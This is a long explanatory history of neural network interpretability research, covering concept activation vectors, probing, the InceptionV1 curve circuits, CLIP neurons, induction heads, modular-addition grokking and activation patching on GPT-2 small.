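For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons, and suppose that on one photograph the zebra score has a slope of 2 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The final score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a weak influence on every photograph scores as high as a strong one.

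Even an arbitrary collection of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and rejected a concept unless its score consistently differed from 0.5. This check removed "dotted" from one layer where it had scored highly for zebras. In the layers that passed the check, "striped" was always the most important texture. With only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered for "dumbbell", consistent with the arms that Google's researchers had seen in their generated images of dumbbells.

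Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment to check the concept scores. They trained networks on pictures with printed captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. The scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw heat maps instead correctly identified which one the network had relied on 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

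Concept activation vectors suggested why a network that graded eye disease in diabetics often gave mild cases too high a grade. The network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that is a sign of a more advanced stage. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight. Deep Blue's team could have made such a change by lowering one number, but a concept activation vector only measures a sign's influence and doesn't provide a way to change it.

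### Information that is present and information that is used

If Hsu had set his closed-file bonus to zero, Deep Blue's chips would still have detected the pattern, but the detection would not have affected the score. A neural network can likewise contain information that doesn't affect its answers. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so to show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes.

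Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Yet a probe classified tense as past or present from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the lists of numbers that initially represented each word, which had been learned from other text. When networks started from random lists instead, probe accuracy dropped sharply.

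In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then checked BERT's predictions with that information removed.

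A probe of BERT could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about broad parts of speech reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the specific directions that carried part-of-speech information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much deleting the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

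Elazar and colleagues deleted the information just before the final prediction, so they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In this test, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When they hid that word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points. To remove grammatical relations between words, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

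Researchers still use probes, including on chess networks and current language models, and they now put much of their care into controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe reflects the network. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute concept activation vectors and again finds that stripes influence the "zebra" classification. *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects deleting a single direction as a test of whether a network needs a piece of information. Belinkov's objection that someone must choose the property in advance still applies to probes. Sparse autoencoders later became popular partly because they don't require that choice.

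*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probes with interventions. Its probes take internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict which will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes, across two models, beat their controls.

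## 2020–2021: circuits in image networks

Naming a neuron "snow" describes what it responds to but doesn't explain how its inputs produce that response. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed to explain this by tracing the weights between neurons. They asked what people would find if they spent thousands of hours following every neuron and its connections. Their examples come mostly from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the network Olah had studied in 2017.

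"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that the basic parts of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can read what a circuit computes from its weights. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones trained for different tasks. The paper took this format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them but reject his account of how new cells form.

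The claim about features had the most evidence, mainly from early layers. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Some of these neurons respond to patterns the team had not thought to look for, which is some evidence that the researchers weren't just seeing the features they expected. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

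Universality had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other networks, but had not systematically compared the weights behind them. Without that comparison, they could not rule out that neurons in different networks responded to the same photographs for different reasons, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would.

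### Reading a car detector from its weights

Olah and colleagues first labelled the neurons, using pictures generated by gradient ascent, so that they could interpret the weights connecting them. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares these pictures to variable names in a computer program, and the weights to the program's code. A researcher who doubts a label can check it by tracing that neuron's weights back another layer, and in principle all the way to the pixels.

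In a convolutional layer, the weights between two kinds of neuron form a small grid, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight at the top of the grid means that activity in the earlier neurons at the top of the patch raises the later neuron's total.

One neuron a little past the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its inputs include neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it weights windows more heavily at the top of its image patch and wheels more heavily at the bottom. A simplified version has only two positions, top and bottom, and leaves out the car body. The window neuron has a weight of 0.5 at the top and −0.5 at the bottom, and the wheel neuron has the reverse. On an upright car, the window neuron outputs 2 at the top and the wheel neuron outputs 2 at the bottom, so the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. On an upside-down car, the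 positions swap and the total is −2, which the network turns into zero. Someone who had read these weights could predict both results without running the network.

Olah and colleagues also traced a longer circuit that recognises dogs' heads over four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The team was surprised that gradient descent had found this method rather than a simpler one, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right.

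These readings leave out the many small weights that each neuron also has from other neurons. The team did not know what most of those weights were for. Many of the published grids also combine two successive steps of the network and ignore an operation between them that sets negative values to zero.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The team tested its account most thoroughly on ten neurons in an earlier layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons for *Curve Detectors* because most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

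Gradient ascent produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the pictures. But for one of the neurons, many of the photographs with the highest activations showed clocks. To check whether it was detecting clocks, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight leading to the neuron. This gave each input's exact contribution to the total, and the large contributions came from the curves in the picture.

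Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated this neuron. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. Almost all the images that strongly activated the neuron were curves, but strong activations are rare, and many of the weaker ones came from the other groups. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and found that some of the images did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The label "curve detector" is therefore most reliable when the neuron's activation is high.

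The researchers rotated photographs to test the angles. As one neuron's activation fell, the next neuron's rose. They also drew curves, which let them vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated a neuron by 24 standard deviations more than the average image from the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the corners became rounder.

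In the drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The word "curve" therefore predicts the response only roughly, even for a neuron this well understood.

### Writing the weights by hand

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. The earliest layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and small curves, and the ten curve detectors combine those into larger curves. A curve is roughly a series of short pieces, each pointing in a slightly different direction. At each point along the curve, a curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors that match the direction there and negative weights from those for the opposite direction. The weights for detectors at other angles follow much the same pattern, rotated, so a researcher who understands one detector mostly understands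 all ten.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to build their own curve detectors. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, and Cammarata expanded the program. The resulting network had hundreds of neurons across five layers. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that it had about 50,000 weights, which had been set without looking at the original network.

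The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of angles and radii, but they handled different colours and textures less well. Because the test compared responses to drawings, it didn't measure how much of InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs the hand-written neurons could recover.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) presents the match as evidence that the explanation accurately describes how InceptionV1 detects curves. The match alone shows only that the explained method works, since different weights might produce similar responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes from its own weights, where the team had originally found the pattern, and the two results together make a strong case.

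This was the closest anyone had come to turning part of a trained image network into something like one of Deep Blue's terms. Hsu had started with an idea about rooks and built a circuit to detect it, whereas Olah and Cammarata worked out the idea behind a circuit that nobody had designed and then rewrote the circuit from scratch. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called this "a very high standard for understanding systems".

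The ten curve detectors make up about 0.1% of InceptionV1's neurons. The hand-written version, which includes the earlier neurons that feed them, covers a few per cent. The ten neurons leave gaps between some of the angles they detect, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that fill these gaps. Each additional detector is a direction that combines several neurons, so a search through single neurons would miss it.

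Later researchers isolated circuits automatically instead of working them out by hand. Andrade (2025) pruned an image network down to a separate circuit for each category, and the circuits were on average 90.9% as accurate as the unpruned network. This comparison is a useful measure of how much a circuit can do without the rest of the network, but the parts left after pruning have no labels, so someone still has to explain them.

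### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers responds to both cats and cars, which had already puzzled Olah in 2017. Gradient ascent produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, rather than a shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated.

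Polysemantic neurons seemed to block the whole programme because researchers can't interpret a weight without knowing what the neurons at both ends stand for. If the cat-and-car neuron has a positive weight to a later neuron, the reason may be that cats' faces are evidence for what the later neuron detects, or that car fronts are, and researchers can't tell which from the weight's value. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine separately.

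The car circuit led to the same difficulty one layer later. Olah and colleagues expected the car detector to feed another car detector, but its output went to several neurons that responded mainly to dogs. They suggested that the network was saving space by letting features overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. In 2023 Olah still considered superposition the central problem for this kind of research, because undiscovered features could suddenly produce unexpected behaviour. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Olah and colleagues had misread both the circuit and the cat-and-car neuron.

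### CLIP's neurons for people and ideas

A neuron can also respond to the same subject in pictures that look nothing alike. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for each picture and its caption. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues examined the part of CLIP that processes pictures in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

Shah's Alignment Newsletter describes a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the word "spider" written in a picture. It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so "Spider-Man" is a somewhat loose name for it. Another neuron responds to images of the words for "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish. Some neurons encode stereotypes, such as one for terrorism that responds to the Middle East.

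The researchers named these neurons based on generated pictures and the photographs that activated them most. This is weaker evidence than they had for the curve detectors, whose weights they could also explain. They also could not find neurons for some things CLIP can recognise. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which part of the city, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that CLIP was combining "California" with "city".

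Finding a complete circuit in CLIP is difficult too. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept only the features in a circuit they had extracted and ablated the rest. CLIP did about as badly as it did with a random set of features of the same size. When the researchers restored the most active 3% of the ablated features, the measure of recovery was 0.50, and with 4% it was 0.98. The extracted circuit evidently depended on features outside it.

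CLIP's response to written words makes it easy to mislead. It correctly labelled an apple as a Granny Smith, but when the researchers taped a paper reading "iPod" to the apple, it labelled the picture an iPod with near certainty. Shah warned against concluding that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because it had to choose one label from a fixed list that didn't include "an apple with a piece of paper on it". More descriptive labels greatly reduced such errors, which suggests that CLIP does represent both the apple and the paper.

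Stanislav Fort used a standard set of small photographs to test how strongly text in an image affects CLIP's labels. CLIP labelled 87.37% of the photographs correctly without added text, and 100% when Fort added the correct word to each one. Changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make CLIP choose the wrong label even with the correct word in view. Adding a second copy of the word restored the right answer, and another round of pixel changes removed it again. Fort tried altering only the word, or only the rest of the picture, but found no clear explanation.

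## 2021–2023: small transformers worked out down to the algorithm

The curve detectors were part of an image network. Language models use a different design, the transformer, so researchers had to work out again what the parts were and how to read the weights between them. Chris Olah had by then joined Anthropic, an AI company. Its paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) started with transformers of one or two layers, small enough that a person might hope to explain all of their behaviour. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96.

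### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in these small models. "Dursley", for example, is three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Training works as it did for AlexNet, except that the correct answer is the next token in a real text. To write a longer passage, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

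The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. This list is the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position in the text. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own results to it. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, another set of weights converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

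Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP layer, whose neurons work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their small models because they had made little progress understanding their neurons. This was a large omission, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

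Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. An attention head compares that position with each position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which add up to one. If one token scores 5 and nine others score 0, the one token gets 94% of the attention. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

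Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these formulas split into two halves that can be studied separately. W_Q and W_K only affect where the head looks, and W_V and W_O only affect what it copies from there. In a one-layer model, multiplying the halves by the embedding and output weights gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. One shows which earlier tokens the head looks at from the current token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely when the head looks at a given token.

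These tables showed that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, making a token more likely if it had already appeared. The tables also explained a strange kind of mistake. If "keep" appeared earlier in the text, one head made "mind" more likely after "in", and "bay" more likely after "at". But the table for copying included only the earlier token and the next one, not the current token ("in" or "at"), so the same head also had to make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

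Each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They fully understood how it worked, but nobody could hold all its contents in their head.

### How an induction head completes a name

In a two-layer model, unlike a one-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer has written. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their two-layer model, this mainly produced what they called induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and reaches "D" again some sentences later, an induction head attends to the earlier "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

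1. At every position, a first-layer head looks one token back and copies what it finds into the stream. The stream at the earlier "urs" now contains the information that the token before it was "D".
2. At the new "D", the induction head in the second layer searches for a position whose previous token was "D". It finds "urs".
3. The induction head copies "urs", which raises the logit for "urs" as the next token.

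Once "urs" is in the text, the same steps lead to "ley". The method doesn't depend on the model having seen the name in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, where knowing ordinary language doesn't help, and the heads still looked at the right places. The weights also had the form this explanation requires. They later found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that looks back over several tokens, so the circuit was somewhat more complicated than these three steps.

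### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this improvement, which happens without any change to the weights, in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and tracked this difference through the training of 34 transformers.

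In-context learning appeared suddenly. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never showed the jump.

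The models' mistakes changed as well. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the jump, a model was worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted a third "Dursley".

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the models' design to let each head mix a token's key, W_K xⱼ, with the previous token's key. This makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

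Their strongest evidence came from ablating single attention heads in trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing these heads also did clear damage, but its size is harder to interpret. Ablation may overstate a head's role if removing the head also disables neurons that depend on its output. It may understate the role if another head does the same job, since removing either one may then make little difference.

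Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and only about 15 training snapshots for some of them. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found individual induction heads that could do more than copy names. One also matched words across English, French and German. Another could follow a made-up rule for labelling pairs of words, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads, and other mechanisms that combine several heads might form at the same time.

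The 2025 paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports ablations in larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance at predicting the next token in artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence that real language models rely on induction heads in a task designed around patterns in the context, but the experiment did not test ordinary text.

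In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads appear when they do, using a simplified two-layer transformer. They found that only three directions in the space of its weights mattered for forming an induction head, and that the training time needed to form one grew with the square of the text's length.

### A network that adds on a circle

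In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Its only task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 − 113 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so the input did not indicate that 56 comes after 55.

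Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons then combine the pairs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

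Finally, the output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when c is the right answer.

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where the modulus is 12 and k = 1. To add 4 and 9, it places them at 120° and 270°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0, and their sines are 0.87 and −1. The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.5 × 0) − (0.87 × −1) = 0.87, and its sine is (0.87 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5. The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, or one o'clock, which is correct because 4 + 9 = 13, and 13 − 12 = 1.

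With only one frequency, the answers 0 and 2 score almost as well as 1. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, separates them:

| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Four other networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

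### Testing the explanation

If the network works this way, its weights should contain waves. Nanda and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

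For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency also accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. When the researchers replaced those outputs with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.

The researchers then removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the parts of the logits that the explanation left out were, on balance, making the network's predictions slightly worse. In another test, they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, above the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

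These tests are more demanding than removing a part and seeing whether the network gets worse, because replacing neurons with formulas also tests whether the researchers know what the neurons compute.

### What happens before the sudden improvement

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers modulo 113. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose quickly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this kind of late jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

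Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to study what happened before the jump. They took snapshots of the network during training and measured two kinds of loss on each. For restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies, to measure how well the circular method works by itself. For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured how well the network could still do on the training sums.

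For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy on new sums barely changed, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the circular method. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the remaining memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped.

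The cause appears to be weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and was also used to train AlexNet. The circular method can reach the same loss with smaller weights than memorising. Less weight decay delayed the jump, and without weight decay or a similar restraint, the jump never happened. When the researchers trained on at least 60% of the sums, the network learned the general method straight away.

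Nanda and colleagues could make these measurements only in hindsight, because they had to know the finished network's frequencies before they could look for them in earlier snapshots. They could not predict when a jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues later described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. They correctly predicted that grokking can also reverse, with a network losing the general method if it continues training on too few examples.

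### The same task, solved differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can arrange its numbers in a circle without adding angles in this way. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention weights so that every token always received the same attention. This prevented the heads from helping to multiply the cosines and sines. The networks with fixed attention still placed the numbers in a circle and gave the right answers, but they used another method.

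Zhong and colleagues named the two methods the Clock and the Pizza. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 4 and 9 lies at 195°. Doubled, this is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is again one o'clock. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. If the numbers lie opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre and has no angle. The method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, which has the same halfway point but a different answer. The networks compensated for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

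The researchers told the methods apart by testing the extra factor. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. As they let attention vary more, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and some may have used a mixture.

Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Nanda and colleagues had found versions of the circular method in every network that they trained with weight decay and that learned to generalise, so the method a network learns evidently depends a good deal on its design and training.

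Even in the networks with circles, part of the explanation was missing. Researchers knew what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave that starts at its own angle φ, and its effect on the answers follows a wave that starts at 2φ. The total over all the neurons is close to an integral:

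∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons in effect estimate the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles, one per neuron. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it possible to show that the network works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this as a test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their short explanation is that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, and copies whatever it attends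 to.

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use the weights to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the program has to assume the worst. The more a proof relies on the explanation, the less calculation it needs, but the accuracy it can guarantee falls:

| How the proof works | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
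|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' actual accuracy was 99.9%, so the explanation accounts for much, but not all, of their performance. Part of the gap comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation ignores. These mostly cancel out in practice, but nobody can explain why, so the proof must allow for all of them adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified three sets of weights separately, the worst possible combined error was far larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They expect this problem to grow in networks with more layers.

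*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for comparing explanations of any network, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity. The proofs are a much harder test than ablation, which usually replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or averages instead of the worst possible values.

### Why the method doesn't scale

Of the networks researchers had studied so far, the addition network came closest to being understood as well as Deep Blue. They could name its parts, since most neurons belong to one frequency and each frequency has a known job. With the formulas and a calculator, they could predict roughly how the network would score each answer, whereas Deep Blue's designers had to run the machine to find out its move. They could also change the network on purpose, though they mainly removed or replaced parts and did not try to make it do something new. Little remained unexplained: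 the 79 neurons that fit no simple formula, about 5% of the variation in the logits, and, until Yip and colleagues studied a related network, how the neurons did their arithmetic.

This success depended on the task. Nanda and colleagues knew what the network was supposed to compute, and mathematicians already had formulas for it, whereas nobody has a similar formula for continuing a news article. Waves were a natural thing to look for because the sums wrap around. The researchers could also check all 12,769 possible inputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs.

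The addition network also performed only one task, whereas a language model performs many, using circuits that share the same weights. Most of a language model's neurons also seemed to be polysemantic, like the cat-and-car neuron. Nanda and colleagues wrote that even their small network had taken a lot of work to analyse by hand, and that larger models would need automatic methods. Some researchers later trained sparse language models, in which most weights are zero, to make the circuits easier to find. Others tried to explain one narrow behaviour at a time in ordinary language models, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect that behaviour.

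## 2022–2024: finding circuits in language models by changing their internals

A probe can find information in a language model that the model doesn't use, as Elazar and colleagues found with BERT. Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information, which a correlation can't establish. Researchers copy an activation from one run into another and change nothing else, so any difference in the second run's output comes from the copied activation.

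### Copying one activation between two prompts

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the first prompt, called the clean prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
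3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one attention head's output at one position, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The usual measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". These logits are invented:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 7 | 11 | −4 |
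| Corrupted, with one head's output copied in | 10 | 8 | 2 |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much of the answer the copy restored:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here it is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%. The shares for different heads don't have to add up to 100%, because heads can duplicate or depend on each other.

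Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from clean to corrupted finds what restores a behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean finds what breaks it. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover it, but corrupting one has no effect. Corrupting one does ruin the answer if the model needs both heads, and restoring only one is then not enough.

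### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The researchers gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the right name, here "Mary", above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

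To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a narrower kind of patching, called path patching. It changes only what one head passes to a chosen target, without going through other heads. They started at the logits and found three heads that strongly favoured "Mary". Then they looked for the heads that controlled where those three looked, and continued backwards. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

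| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first, and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
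| Name mover | 3 | Look at "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if a researcher removes them |

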